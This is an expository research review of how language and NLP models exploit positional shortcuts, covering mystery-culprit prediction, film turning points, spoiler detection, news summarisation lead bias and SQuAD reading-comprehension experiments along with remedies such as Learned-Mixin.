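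Wagner and colleagues report no test of whether o3-mini had memorised these famous stories, so memory may also contribute. In a related check, they had Gemini 1.5 Flash continue real stories after three passages. For four of the eight stories, more than half of the continuations named the true culprit. The model may have memorised the stories, or the opening passages may already have made the culprits look guilty.

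In a separate experiment, twenty people read six of the Holmes stories and five of the Poirot stories between them, choosing from four suspects after each passage. Their accuracy was 0.751 for Holmes and 0.661 for Poirot, which was 0.067 and 0.325 higher than the gullible reader's on the same stories. Wagner and colleagues call this difference the *fair play score* and treat it as a sign that the clues help capable readers.

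The participants' lead could also come from genre knowledge. They were free to distrust the obvious suspect, while the gullible reader was told not to think about the writer. Ruling out one innocent suspect of four raises the chance of a correct guess from 25% to 33%, even if the reader ignores every clue. The participants may have used position too. A screenshot of the last page of the online form shows "Page 22 of 22", so they could probably see how much of the story was left.

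Genre knowledge can also mislead people. On the Holmes story "The Man with the Twisted Lip", the participants did worse than the gullible reader. Wagner and colleagues suggest that the participants expected a twist and discounted the obvious suspect, whereas the model took the clues at face value. If so, the participants also relied on a shortcut, which failed because the story broke the convention.

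But the answer key may be the problem instead. It lists the beggar Hugh Boone as the culprit and the missing man, Neville St. Clair, as an innocent suspect. In Conan Doyle's story, Boone is St. Clair in disguise, and nobody has killed him. A participant who saw through the disguise could reasonably choose St. Clair and lose the point. The list of suspects also lacked a "nobody" option, so a reader who realised that there was no murder could not say so. Christie's "The Disappearance of Mr. Davenheim" has a similar problem, because one of the supposedly innocent suspects is Davenheim in disguise.

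### Knowing how the stories are made

For the stories written by language models, Wagner and colleagues also tested whether reading earlier stories by the same generator helps. They gave the experienced reader zero to nine earlier stories before each new one. They report that much of its advantage appears even with no earlier stories.

However, a model given no earlier stories still gets useful information from outside the story, because the prompt gives the total number of paragraphs and states that the clues will point to the wrong character until the end. From this alone, the model can distrust the leading suspect and anticipate when the reveal will come. The result suggests that a description of the stories' usual structure can replace example stories, but it doesn't show that the model solves the cases from their clues.

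The size of the effect is also uncertain. On the stories that people read too, the experienced reader's average lead over the gullible reader across ten generators was 0.164 with no earlier stories and 0.180 with nine. On the full set, the lead was 0.086 with none and 0.180 with nine, so only about half of it was present without earlier stories. The published nine-story figures are identical in the two sets for every generator, which looks like an error in one of them.

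When a generator has little variety, its culprits are predictable even if the clues are useless. If it always makes the butler guilty, a reader who knows this can name him from the first paragraph and score 100%. The know-it-all gets the same score, because Wagner and colleagues estimate its probabilities by having the generator finish the story several times and counting how often each character is guilty. The butler is guilty every time, so the story appears perfectly solvable from the first paragraph.

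Nine of Gemini 1.5 Pro's ten culprits were named Blackwood. All ten victims were Blackwoods too, so suspecting the victim's family might have worked about as well as remembering the name. After nine earlier stories, the experienced reader led the gullible reader by 0.308, while the know-it-all led by 0.234. In theory, no reader can beat the know-it-all on average, but the estimate was noisy because it used only five continuations at each point.

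Patterns other than names can also give away a culprit. In seven of Gemini 3 Flash's ten stories, the know-it-all gave the true culprit a probability above 50% by the third paragraph, although no surname belonged to more than three of the ten culprits. Wagner and colleagues mention "placing the culprit in a stereotyped narrative position" as one way this can happen in general, but they don't test whether Gemini 3 Flash's stories have such a positional regularity.

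### Novels a model may remember

*WHODUNIT* (Gupta, 2025), inspired by Sutskever's interview, tested three models from the GPT-4 family on out-of-copyright mysteries. GPT-4 Turbo named the right culprit in 83.5% of cases, GPT-4o in 82.7% and the smaller GPT-4o mini in 74.1%. Gupta expects that the models saw these books in training, along with notes and blog posts that identify the culprits.

Gupta changed the names in the stories to interfere with such memories. One version swaps the names of all the characters, and the others replace them with the names of Harry Potter characters, Hollywood celebrities or Bollywood celebrities. A model that remembers only that James Windibank is guilty in the Holmes story "A Case of Identity" gets no help from that memory once Windibank has a different name.

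Accuracy was highest with the original names and fell noticeably when Gupta swapped them all. The effect of famous names is unclear, because Gupta reports in the abstract that they lowered accuracy but in the results section that accuracy rose with them. In *Watson & Holmes*, Leelawat and Griffin (2026) report that changing names lowered accuracy by about 1 to 3%.

The models may have relied on memory even if changing the names lowered their performance only slightly. "A Case of Identity" is about a man who disguises himself to court his own stepdaughter, and a model that has memorised this plot can recognise it and find the stepfather's new name in the text. A larger drop wouldn't prove that the models had relied on memory, because changing names can also make a story harder to follow.

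Gupta's test has another weakness as a measure of deduction. The dataset's stories contain their reveals, and Gupta does not describe removing them before the model answers. If the reveals were left in, a model could answer by finding the page where the detective names the culprit.

### Cases that are not online

Leelawat and Griffin avoid most of the memory problem by using a commercial board game whose publisher doesn't distribute the case texts online. They tested models on eleven cases, each with an introduction and about 15 location cards. The cases average 2,900 words. The solver chooses which location to visit next and answers the same open questions after the introduction and after every card. GPT-4.1 grades each answer from 0 to 3. Its grades exactly matched those of human markers 87.4% of the time, compared with 88.6% between human markers.

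The overall score is the average of the final score and the mean score across all stages, so it rewards solving a case early. Five computer science students averaged 1.43, and the best scored 1.80. GPT-4.1 scored 1.45, GPT-5 scored 2.10 and o3-pro scored 2.14. Leelawat and Griffin estimate that GPT-5 outperforms 98% of people, with a 95% confidence interval of 86% to 100%. The human sample is very small, but the newest model tested dates from August 2025, so the results probably understate what current models can do.

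The design also gives the solver few chances to use positional shortcuts. The solver never sees the written solution, so a rule about when the reveal comes would be useless. It chooses its own route, so most clues have no fixed place in the text.

Familiarity with how mysteries usually turn out could still help a model. GPT-5 was ahead of the average student straight after the introduction, before it had visited any locations. This early lead was larger on questions that required more induction, which Leelawat and Griffin define as generalising from previous observations. Genre familiarity could produce such a lead, though the evidence for the link with induction is fairly weak and the induction ratings came from a version of GPT-5. The lead grew during the middle of the cases, as more clues came in, which is harder to explain by genre familiarity alone.

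### Changing only the number of paragraphs left

None of these results measures how much a model relies on position. To measure this, an experimenter would have to move or remove the reveal, or change how much of the story seems to remain, while keeping the clues the same. A limited search of papers since June 2025 found no study that moves or removes the reveal for a current model, though one may exist.

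One version of this test would be easy to run with the prompt that Wagner and colleagues wrote for the experienced reader. The experimenter could stop a story after paragraph 15 and tell the model in some runs that the story has 16 paragraphs and in others that it has 40. The clues would be identical, so a consistent difference in the model's probabilities would have to come from the stated length.

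Some difference would be reasonable, because in a story with a planned twist, someone who looks guilty with 25 paragraphs to go is more likely to be innocent than someone who looks guilty just before the end. It would be more worrying if the model made the same adjustment after learning that the text was a police report, where nobody has planned a twist.

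## How far position alone gets in film plots, reviews and news

Research on film plots and news articles has included position-only baselines, unlike the study of the television crime series. A study of book reviews at least measured where the relevant sentences fall. Position is a useful clue in all of these datasets, but it is less clear that every model trained on them relies on it.

### Turning points in films

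Screenwriting manuals recommend five turning points for a film and a position for each. An opportunity sets the story going, a change of plans gives the main character a goal, a point of no return commits them to it, a major setback makes everything fall apart, and a climax resolves the story. Papalampidi, Keller and Lapata (2019), in *Movie Plot Analysis via Turning Point Identification*, tested whether a model could find these turning points in the Wikipedia plot synopses of 99 films. Annotators chose one sentence for each turning point. The researchers trained the models on 84 of the films and tested them on the other 15.

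The films follow the manuals closely. In the training synopses, the climax comes 89.4% of the way through on average, with a standard deviation of only 4.7 percentage points. A predictor can therefore always pick the sentence near that point without using the text's content.

In the synopsis of *Panic Room*, a thriller about burglars who trap a mother and daughter, this rule correctly picks the break-in as the opportunity and the daughter's seizure as the point of no return. For the major setback, it wrongly picks a minor sentence in which a burglar explains why he took the job. For the climax, it picks the sentence just before the correct one.

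| Predictor | Exact sentence found | Average distance from the right sentence (% of synopsis) |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 2.0% | 37.8 |
| Positions recommended by the manuals | 22.0% | 7.5 |
| Usual positions in the training films | 28.0% | 7.3 |
| Basic model | 34.7% | 6.8 |
| Model with separate encoders for each turning point and information about the characters | 41.3% | 7.3 |
| Second human annotator (five films) | 64.0% | 4.3 |

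The model with the most exact matches for turning points clearly beats the positional guess on that measure, but the two tie on average distance. The exact-match score counts all misses equally, whereas average distance depends heavily on how large they are. The positional guess misses 72% of the time. Dividing its average distance by that share gives a typical miss of about 10% of the synopsis, or between three and four sentences. The model misses only 59% of the time, but typically by about 12%, or just over four sentences.

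Exact matches are better evidence that the model uses the text. If the test films resemble the training films, a rule based only on position can hardly do better than always choosing the most common place, so position can't easily explain the model's lead. But the lead is about 31 correct sentences to 21, out of 75, and some of it could be luck.

The turning points also differ in ways the average distance doesn't show. If positions follow a bell curve, guessing the average position misses by about 0.8 standard deviations, which gives the estimates in the fourth column below. These estimates average 6.9%, close to the measured 7.3%.

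| Turning point | Average position (%) | Standard deviation | Estimated miss of a positional guess | Miss of the model with character information | Distance between two annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunity | 11.4 | 6.7 | 5.4 | 7.2 | 3.3 |
| Change of plans | 31.9 | 11.3 | 9.0 | 9.4 | 5.0 |
| Point of no return | 50.7 | 12.2 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 10.6 |
| Major setback | 74.2 | 8.4 | 6.7 | 5.2 | 1.1 |
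| Climax | 89.4 | 4.7 | 3.8 | 3.5 | 1.5 |

On these estimates, the model improves on position only for the setback and, slightly, for the climax. The annotators nearly agreed on where these two events occur, so the synopses contain a lot of information about them that the model failed to use. But two readers of the synopsis disagreed about the point of no return by roughly as much as a positional guess would miss it, so that event may not have a clear location.

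### Position built into the film models

The comparison is harder to interpret because Papalampidi and colleagues also gave the models information about position. For each turning point, a model could choose only from sentences within one standard deviation of the usual position. For the climax of a typical synopsis, that leaves about three sentences.

Under the same bell-curve assumption, a sentence chosen at random from these windows would be about 8% of the synopsis away from the right one, compared with 37.8% for one chosen from the whole synopsis. The models did only slightly better, at 6.8% to 7.5%. The windows alone could therefore account for nearly all of the models' advantage over chance on this measure.

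The windows also limit the models, which can't choose a sentence more than one standard deviation from the average position, however well they interpret the plot. On a bell curve, about a third of the values lie that far from the average.

Position mattered even more when they moved from synopses to full screenplays. They had no annotated screenplays to train on, so they labeled scenes by position. Scenes inside the window for a turning point counted as relevant to it, and all others as irrelevant. A model can fit these labels by learning where scenes occur in the screenplay.

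One of the simpler methods picked the scenes that shared the most distinctive words with the synopsis sentence describing a turning point. By itself, this method missed by 53.1% of the screenplay on average, because the same names and words recur throughout a film. Restricting it to the positional windows reduced the miss to 13.3%. Guessing the usual position without any word matching missed by only 10.8%, so the reduction is not evidence that the method got better at finding the right events.

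Wilmot and Keller (2020), in *Modelling Suspense in Short Stories as Uncertainty Reduction over Neural Representation*, used the same synopses to test a model of suspense trained on short stories without labelled turning points. They took the most suspenseful sentence in each positional window as the model's prediction. The best version missed by 7.8%, so it did not improve on the manuals' positions, which ignore the story and missed by 7.5%. Wilmot and Keller consider this result impressive for a model with no training on the task. The suspense measure did contribute something, since picking sentences by their word overlap with their neighbours gave an error of 12.7%.

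### Later models on stories

Later work shows that models can do much better than guessing from position. In *M-SENSE*, Vijayaraghavan and Roy (2023) trained a transformer to find the climax and resolution of personal stories from Reddit, using both the text and estimates of what the narrator wants and feels. Position is a weaker clue in these stories. Guessing the usual place of the climax missed by 15.8% of the story, while their model missed by 4.2%. The model's F1 for the climax was 0.69, against 0.27 for the positional guess.

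After further training on the film synopses, the model missed the major setback by 4.2% and the climax by 2.4%, compared with 5.2% and 3.5% for the best 2019 model. A guess based on position alone would miss by an estimated 6.7% and 3.8%. The setback result is stronger evidence than the climax result, because the climax varies so little in position that even such a guess comes close.

The general-purpose language models of 2024 did not clearly do better than position alone. In *Are Large Language Models Capable of Generating Human-Level Narratives?*, Tian, Huang and colleagues (2024) asked five of them to find the same five turning points in synopses of about 38 sentences. Gemini 1.0 Pro averaged 31.3%, Claude 3 Opus 30.6% and GPT-4 25.3%, while humans averaged 46.6%. The study had no position-only baseline. The 28% from the 2019 study isn't directly comparable, because the films and annotation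 rules were different, but it suggests that such a baseline could have been competitive. The models could easily have used position, because every sentence in the prompt was numbered to help them count. These models are more than two years old, so the scores probably understate what current ones can do.

Tian and colleagues also found that in stories written by GPT-4, the first three turning points came at about the same places as in human stories, but the setback and climax came earlier. Predictions based on where these two events usually fall in human films would therefore be too late.

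### Spoilers in book reviews

Book reviewers who give away the ending tend to do it late in the review. In *Fine-Grained Spoiler Detection from Large-Scale Review Corpora*, Wan, Misra and colleagues (2019) collected about 1.4 million reviews from Goodreads, a website where reviewers can tag individual sentences as spoilers. Reviewers had tagged about 3.2% of the 17.7 million sentences. Randomly chosen sentences would fall halfway through a review on average, but the tagged ones tended to come later and to appear several in a row.

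Both patterns influenced the design of the detector, SpoilerNet. One part of the network turns the words of a sentence into a list of numbers. A second part, the sentence encoder, runs through the whole review in both directions, so its output for each sentence reflects the sentences before and after it. The detector never receives a sentence's position as an input. But a recurrent network can count, as the earlier LSTM experiments showed, and one that starts from both ends could learn how late in the review a sentence comes, or whether the previous sentence was a spoiler.

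Wan and colleagues tested a simpler version of the detector with and without its sentence encoder. Their main score is the chance that the detector ranks a randomly chosen spoiler sentence above a randomly chosen ordinary one, so guessing gives 0.5. Removing the encoder lowered the score from 0.901 to 0.790 over all reviews, and from 0.884 to 0.836 when they compared only sentences from the same review.

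The smaller drop within reviews suggests that position was not the encoder's main contribution. Position should help most with ranking sentences from the same review, and it helps little with identifying which reviews contain spoilers. The encoder can help identify those reviews by passing along what the rest of the review is about. Even the drop within reviews reflects both position and information from neighbouring sentences, in unknown proportions.

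The detector also worked fairly well without either. The simpler version scored 0.783 on a separate collection of single-sentence comments about television programmes, which have no position within a review.

The published errors suggest that the detector responds to neighbouring sentences and vocabulary. In a review of *The Fault in Our Stars*, it gave a harmless remark about the heroine a spoiler probability of 0.70, possibly because the remark named her and came straight after a real spoiler. In a review of *Murder on the Orient Express*, it gave 0.59 to a sentence saying that someone is killed, which readers would expect in a murder mystery. A few examples can't rule out a positional shortcut, but nothing in the study shows that the detector learned one. One could test for it by moving the same spoiler, along with its neighbouring sentences, to different places in a review.

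### Copying the first three sentences of the news

The opening sentences of a news report often summarize it well, so researchers use the first three as a baseline summary called *lead-3*. Grenander, Dong and colleagues (2019), in *Countering the Effects of Lead Bias in News Summarization*, describe a cricket report where this works well because it begins with the result, the leading batsmen and the date of the next match. Lead-3 fails on a story about an Indiana pizza shop that closed after an online threat, because the article opens with a question about what it costs to stand up for one's beliefs.

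Some networks summarise an article by selecting sentences from it. The usual score, ROUGE, measures how much wording a summary shares with one that a person wrote. On articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, copying the first three sentences, a method called lead-3, scored 40.1 for single-word overlap. BanditSum, one of the best networks of the time, scored 41.7 after training on 287,000 articles. The best possible choice of three sentences, made with the human summary in view, scored 56.5. BanditSum's improvement over lead-3 was therefore about a tenth of the improvement that was possible.

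About 70% of the sentences that BanditSum selected were among the first three in the article, compared with 27% of the sentences in the best possible summaries. This gap doesn't necessarily show that BanditSum relies too much on position. If the first sentence is the best choice in 30% of articles and no other sentence is best in more than 5%, a program that can't tell which kind of article it has should choose the first sentence every time. Heavy use of the opening may mean that the network has little other information to use.

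In *Content Selection in Deep Learning Models of Summarization*, Kedzie, McKeown and Daumé (2018) tested how well a network summarises when it can't learn from position. They trained one copy of a summariser on normal documents and another on documents with the sentences in random order, then had both summarise normal documents. The scores below are the percentage of word pairs in the human summary that also appear in the automatic one.

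| Documents | Copying the opening | Trained on normal order | Trained on shuffled order |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail | 24.4 | 25.6 | 21.7 |
| *New York Times* | 32.3 | 35.7 | 25.6 |
| DUC news collection | 21.5 | 22.8 | 21.2 |
| Personal stories from Reddit | 10.9 | 13.6 | 13.5 |
| Office meetings | 2.0 | 5.5 | 6.0 |
| Medical articles | 9.3 | 17.7 | 14.9 |

On all three news collections, the network trained on shuffled articles was worse at identifying the important sentences than a rule that copies the opening regardless of content. Its training data had the same words and human summaries as that of the copy trained on unshuffled articles. On stories and meetings, shuffling made no significant difference or helped.

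The networks also needed little of the wording in news. When Kedzie and colleagues blanked out every noun in training and testing, the score fell only from 25.4 to 25.3 on CNN and Daily Mail articles, compared with a drop from 5.5 to 3.8 on meetings. The researchers suspect that the news models mostly learned to recognise the style of an article's beginning.

The medical articles show that a poor lead baseline doesn't rule out a positional shortcut. Copying their openings works badly, yet shuffling the sentences still lowered the score by 2.8 points. The important sentences may tend to appear somewhere other than the start, so a different positional rule would work better. Or the network may have needed the original sentence order to follow the text. *Earlier Isn't Always Better* (Jung, Kang and colleagues, 2019) compared nine collections and found a substantial position bias in news but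 not in academic papers or meeting minutes, which makes the second explanation somewhat more plausible.

### Reversing the articles

Shuffling an article's sentences removes the usual positions, but it also separates sentences that belong together. Grenander and colleagues therefore added a version with the sentences in reverse order, so that each one keeps its neighbours. Another version had a sentence from an unrelated article at the top. They trained copies of BanditSum on the different versions and tested each copy on all of them. The scores are averages of three kinds of ROUGE.

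| Predictor | Normal articles | Shuffled | Reversed | Unrelated first sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead-3 | 32.7 | 22.8 | 17.9 | 27.7 |
| Trained on normal articles | 33.9 | 26.2 | 20.7 | 31.7 |
| Trained on shuffled articles | 30.9 | 29.7 | 29.8 | 30.0 |
| Trained on reversed articles | 21.4 | 26.3 | 33.6 | 21.6 |

The copy trained on normal articles lost 13 points when the articles were reversed. The copy trained on reversed articles could still summarise them, scoring 33.6, almost as much as the first copy scored on normal articles. The first copy failed because it had learned where important sentences usually appear, and reversing the articles moved them. This is much stronger evidence of a positional shortcut than a score close to lead-3.

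The first copy did more than reproduce the opening, though. With an unrelated sentence at the top, lead-3 lost 5 points but this copy lost only about 2, so it must often have detected that the sentence did not belong.

The copy trained on shuffled articles shows why a strong baseline can't prove that a model uses position. It scored 30.9 on normal articles, slightly below lead-3, and a model that copied the opening imperfectly could have scored the same. But this copy used a different method. Shuffling had removed any advantage in favoring the opening during training, and reversing the articles barely changed the copy's score, while lead-3's fell to 17.9.

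A model that relies on position can also score well on average but poorly on unusual articles. Grenander and colleagues selected the 100 test articles whose best summary sentences came latest. BanditSum scored 21.6 on them, close to lead-3 at 20.2 and about half of the best possible score of 42.2. Such articles were often about British football, while those whose best sentences came earliest were often about British politics. A user who mostly reads match reports would therefore get worse summaries than they would expect from the overall score.

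### Attempts to reduce the preference

How much a summariser relies on position depends partly on its training data. *Classify or Select* (2016) describes an early summariser with a separate, readable weight for position, which became very low when the sentences in each training article were shuffled. But when Grenander and colleagues trained BanditSum on shuffled articles and then on normal ones, it chose opening sentences as often as before, because the second stage still rewarded that choice.

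An extra training objective worked better. It encouraged the network to rate each sentence in an article in proportion to its overlap with the human summary. The share of selected sentences from the opening fell from 70% to 65%, and the average score rose by about 0.15 points. The gain is statistically reliable but very small, as one would expect if the network still couldn't recognise most of the important sentences further down.

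Later summarisers built on BERT, a pretrained transformer, also relied on sentence position. *Conditional Neural Generation using Sub-Aspect Functions for Extractive News Summarization* (2020) describes a model that users can steer towards importance, diversity or position. Shuffling the sentences in the test articles sharply lowered the scores of an ordinary BERT summariser and of the steerable model when set to position, but the steerable model's scores fell far less when it was set to importance or diversity. On meeting transcripts, the importance setting scored 34.8 for single-word overlap, compared with 26.9 for the ordinary BERT summariser.

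These news systems all date from 2016 to 2020 and learned to select sentences from articles whose human summaries drew heavily on the opening. Current language models have had much broader training, so these results can't show whether a current model asked for a summary draws mainly on the opening of an article, the end or neither. A reasonable first test would be to give it each article in normal and reversed order and check which sentences its summaries draw on.

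## Reading-comprehension models trained on answers in the first sentence

Reversing news articles showed that a summariser can learn from its training data which part of an article to draw from. Reading comprehension allows a more precise version of that experiment because each question has a short answer in a known position and researchers can select training questions by that position.

The task is *extractive question answering*, in which a model receives a question and a passage and marks the words in the passage that answer the question. For example, a passage about the University of Notre Dame mentions that the magazine *The Juggler* "is released twice a year". If the question is how often the magazine comes out, the model should mark "twice". The model gives every word in the passage two probabilities, one that the answer starts there and one that it ends there, and marks the most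 likely stretch. This takes less computation than composing an answer from a whole vocabulary, but it means that the model's output is a position. Ko and colleagues suspected that predicting positions could have side effects.

### Skewed training sets cut from SQuAD

The researchers used the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD), which has about 98,000 questions that people wrote about Wikipedia paragraphs. From the 87,599 training questions, they kept only the 28,263 with answers in the first sentence. They also drew a random sample of the same size from the full training set to separate the effect of the skewed answer positions from the effect of having less data.

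The researchers trained three models on each set: BiDAF, a recurrent network from 2017, and two transformers, BERT and XLNet. XLNet encodes the distances between words instead of their absolute positions. They tested the models on the ordinary SQuAD development set, where 34% of the answers are in the first sentence. F1 here measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one.

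| Model | Random sample, all answers | Skewed set, all answers | Skewed set, answers in first sentence | Skewed set, answers elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 70.5 | 27.9 | 72.9 | 4.3 |
| BERT | 85.1 | 37.5 | 85.8 | 12.1 |
| XLNet | 88.3 | 45.3 | 87.2 | 16.8 |

BERT learned to answer questions about first sentences as well as one could expect, but it learned to answer almost no others. XLNet did slightly better, so encoding distances may help a little. However, its published scores are slightly inconsistent, since the last two columns should average to about 41, not 45.3.

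Tran and Kretchmar (2023), in *Single-Sentence Reader*, repeated the experiment with the base and large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and SpanBERT. Models trained only on first-sentence answers had an average F1 of 91.1 on questions with such answers and 22.9 on the rest. Copies trained on an ordinary sample of the same size scored 90.3 and 89.8. On the later answers, BERT trained on first-sentence answers scored 17.5 in both sizes, and the large versions of RoBERTa and SpanBERT scored lower than the base versions.

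Models can also learn a positional shortcut when the answers are in later sentences. When Ko and colleagues trained BERT only on answers in the second sentence, it scored 43.1 on the ordinary test set, and with answers only in the fifth sentence or later it scored 66.7. The training sets with later answers were smaller, so the amount of data can't explain BERT's better results with them. A more likely reason is that the answers' positions were less regular, because the word at which the fifth sentence begins varies between passages and "fifth or later" includes many sentences. BiDAF did badly when trained on any of these sets, scoring between 16 and 26.

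### What changed inside BERT

Each layer of BERT gives every word in a passage a new list of numbers. Ko and colleagues used cosine similarity to compare each new list with the word's original one, as a rough measure of how much information about the word had survived. In the last layer of the model trained on answers in the first sentence, similarity was high for the first few words of the passage and then dropped. BERT trained on the full dataset had lower similarity at the start of the passage.

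They also measured how closely this similarity correlated with the model's final score for each word. The correlation was much higher in the skewed model, especially in the last few layers. They concluded that the model's predictions relied heavily on information about the first few words.

This is a correlation, but they also tested whether it was causal by adding a term to the training objective that rewarded BERT for keeping the same amount of word information at every position. If uneven information were the main reason for the failure, this should have helped a lot, but F1 rose only from 37.5 to 40.0. Either the extra term was too weak to even out the information, or the unevenness was mostly a symptom.

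Ko and colleagues also tried randomizing the position numbers that BERT receives. For each passage, they drew 384 numbers at random from 1 to 512, sorted them and assigned them to the words in order. F1 rose to 50.5. The improvement may have been limited because the first sentence still had the lowest numbers.

### Training with a positional prior and then dropping it

The most successful remedy adds a fixed positional prior to the model's predictions during training and removes it afterwards. The combined probability that the answer starts at word i is

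p̂ᵢ = softmax(log pᵢ + g × rᵢ)

where pᵢ is the model's own probability and *softmax* rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The prior rᵢ is the share of training answers found in that sentence of the passage, so in the skewed set it is 1 for words in the first sentence and 0 for all others. (Ko and colleagues label this term a log probability, but their definition uses the share itself.) The same formula applies to the end of the answer. Training improves p̂, but at test time the model uses only p.

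The weight g was crucial. In Bias Product, the simpler version, g is always 1. In Learned-Mixin, the network learns g for each question, and for BERT it averaged 7.42. A large weight is expected here because the prior is right about every training question, so raising g always lowers the loss.

To see why the weight matters, suppose a passage has 150 words, 25 of them in the first sentence, and the model has no information about where the answer starts.

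| Weight of the prior | Probability on the first sentence | Loss the model could still save by learning to look there |
|---|---|---|
| No prior | 17% | 1.79 nats |
| 1 | 35% | 1.04 nats |
| 7.42 | 99.7% | 0.003 nats |

When the prior has a large weight, the model gains almost nothing from learning the position. It can lower its loss only by identifying which words in the first sentence answer the question. Later words already have a combined probability near zero, so training barely lowers their scores. Once the prior is removed, the model can also apply whatever it has learned about matching questions to answers to those later words.

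The results fit this explanation. With Bias Product, BERT's F1 rose only to 42.2. Learned-Mixin raised it to 81.6, close to the 85.1 of the model trained on the random sample.

| Model | First sentence, before and after Learned-Mixin | Elsewhere, before and after | All answers, before and after | All answers, with training sentences shuffled instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 72.9 → 66.8 | 4.3 → 60.8 | 27.9 → 62.8 | 65.2 |
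| BERT | 85.8 → 85.2 | 12.1 → 79.8 | 37.5 → 81.6 | 81.9 |
| XLNet | 87.2 → 82.1 | 16.8 → 77.7 | 45.3 → 79.2 | 86.2 |

Simply shuffling the sentences of each training passage worked better than the remedy for all three models, as the last column shows. Ko and colleagues reject shuffling because it leaves finer regularities in place, such as the position of a word within its sentence, and because a model can't learn from a scrambled passage how to combine sentences. Both objections are reasonable, but SQuAD doesn't test the second one well, because most of its questions need only one sentence.

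Learned-Mixin also helped less on NewsQA, a dataset of CNN articles. BERT scored 28.0 when trained only on questions answered in the first sentence. Learned-Mixin raised the score to 44.5, still far below the 69.9 that BERT reached when trained on the whole dataset. Part of that gap must come from the amount of data, because the first-sentence set had only 17,000 questions.

Tran and Kretchmar tried to remove position from the task. Their system rewrites each sentence so that it makes sense alone, has the model produce an answer from each one, and keeps the answer with the highest confidence. At first this scored only 50.8 on answers outside the first sentence, because the model had never been trained on sentences without an answer and could assign high confidence to an answer from any sentence. Adding questions with no answer to the training data raised the score to 73.4. However, the score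 on first-sentence answers was 81.2, ten points below the ordinary skewed models. Rewriting sometimes loses information needed to answer the question, such as which stadium a sentence about "the $1.2 billion stadium" refers to.

### Position relative to the question's words

A model can also learn a positional shortcut that doesn't depend on the first sentence. For example, the question "How often is Notre Dame's the Juggler published?" shares the word "is" with the text "is released twice a year", where the answer comes two words after "is". A model could learn to find a word from the question and look just to its right.

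*Look to the Right* (Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa, 2022) defines the *relative position* d as the signed distance from the answer to the nearest word in its sentence that also appears in the question. It is negative if that word comes before the answer, positive if it comes after, and zero if the answer contains it. For example, d is −2 when the shared word is two words before the answer. In SQuAD and three other datasets, the values of d cluster around zero.

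They trained BERT on four sets of SQuAD questions, each restricted to a range of relative positions d, and measured F1 separately for each position. An asterisk marks the positions that occurred in training.

| Training questions | d ≤ −3 | d = −1 | d = 0 | d = 1 | d ≥ 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 82.2* | 90.3* | 86.5* | 92.5* | 81.4* |
| Shared word before the answer | 78.2* | 88.4* | 67.8 | 71.6 | 69.5 |
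| Shared word right next to the answer | 65.6 | 88.7* | 70.0 | 90.9* | 66.4 |
| Shared word inside the answer | 60.8 | 73.1 | 82.9* | 67.7 | 52.9 |
| Shared word after the answer | 68.0 | 74.1 | 63.2 | 90.3* | 75.4* |

The restricted sets had only 21,000 to 33,000 questions, and there was no random sample of the same size for comparison. But the models lost at most about 6 points on relative positions they had seen, and between 9 and 29 on the others (counting distances of exactly two words, which the table leaves out), so the smaller data size probably explains only part of the loss. The losses were still much smaller than for first-sentence answers, where BERT lost more than 70 points. These models had learned to prefer the positions they had seen, but they could often find answers elsewhere.

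A test of absolute position would not detect this shortcut. If an experimenter moves the sentence about *The Juggler* from the start of the passage to the end, "twice" is still two words to the right of "is", so the model finds it as easily as before. The experimenter may then conclude that the model doesn't rely on position at all. To expose the shortcut, the experimenter would have to reword the sentence, for example as "Twice a year, students release The Juggler", so that the nearest shared word follows the answer. A drop in the score would still be a little ambiguous, because the new wording might be harder to read for other reasons.

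To counter this shortcut, Shinoda and colleagues reused Learned-Mixin with a different prior. They trained a second BERT whose only input was whether each word in the passage also occurs in the question, so it could predict answers only from their position relative to the shared words. When the main model was trained only on answers to the right of a shared word, this method raised its F1 from 71.6 to 82.7 for answers just to the left of one, but lowered it from 88.4 to 86.3 for answers just to the right. A hand-written prior kept the scores on familiar positions but hardly helped on new ones.

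With ordinary training on all of SQuAD, BERT still scored about eight points lower when the nearest word shared with the question was three or more words from the answer. Such questions are rarer in training, so a shortcut could explain the gap. But the remedy left those scores almost unchanged, at 82.5 and 81.2, which suggests that long distances are also harder in themselves.

### Measuring how easily models learn each shortcut

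Real data also contains shortcuts that models could learn instead of position. In the experiment described earlier, Shinoda and colleagues compared answer position with word matching and type matching, and the models learned position most easily.

Neither model relied on position alone. A model that did would do equally badly on every question whose answer lies outside the first sentence, but both BERT and RoBERTa did better on these questions when word matching or type matching still worked than when all three shortcuts failed. RoBERTa also did better than BERT when all three failed. The two models have the same architecture, so this difference must come from their earlier training on general text.

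To put a number on learnability, Shinoda and colleagues built training sets in which only one shortcut works and measured how many bits it takes to transmit the right answers to someone who has only the questions and passages. They divided each set into portions, starting with 0.1% of the data and roughly doubling at each step. A model trained on all the portions so far predicts the answers in the next one, and the cost is

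L = Σ −log₂ p(right answer)

summed over every question. For the first portion, the formula uses a uniform guess. A shortcut that the model picks up from few examples makes the later answers cheap to transmit, so L is small.

On NaturalQuestions, a dataset of Google searches, BERT needed only about half as many bits for position as for word matching or type matching. On SQuAD the difference was smaller, with 3.3 bits per question for position, 3.5 for word matching and 4.1 for type matching. The sets for the three shortcuts contain different questions, so some of the difference may reflect how hard the questions are apart from the shortcuts.

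### How many counterexamples remove a shortcut

Shinoda and colleagues then trained BERT on 5,000 SQuAD questions and varied the share of counterexamples, which are questions the shortcut can't solve. They looked for the share at which the model did equally well on counterexamples and on questions the shortcut can solve. They repeated the experiment with 4,000 questions from RACE, a multiple-choice reading test.

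| Task | Shortcut | Share of counterexamples at which scores are equal |
|---|---|---|
| Marking an answer | Look in the first sentence | 70% |
| Marking an answer | Look in the sentence most similar to the question | Not reached at almost any share |
| Marking an answer | Pick the only entity of the right type | Not reached at almost any share |
| Multiple choice | Use a word that often occurs in right options ("and") | 80% |
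| Multiple choice | Choose the option with the most words in common with the text | 90% |

They conclude that the more learnable a shortcut is, the fewer counterexamples it takes to remove it. They cite an earlier study of simple grammatical tasks in which cues that were easier to extract instead needed more counterexamples. The studies used different criteria, and five shortcuts are too few to establish a general rule.

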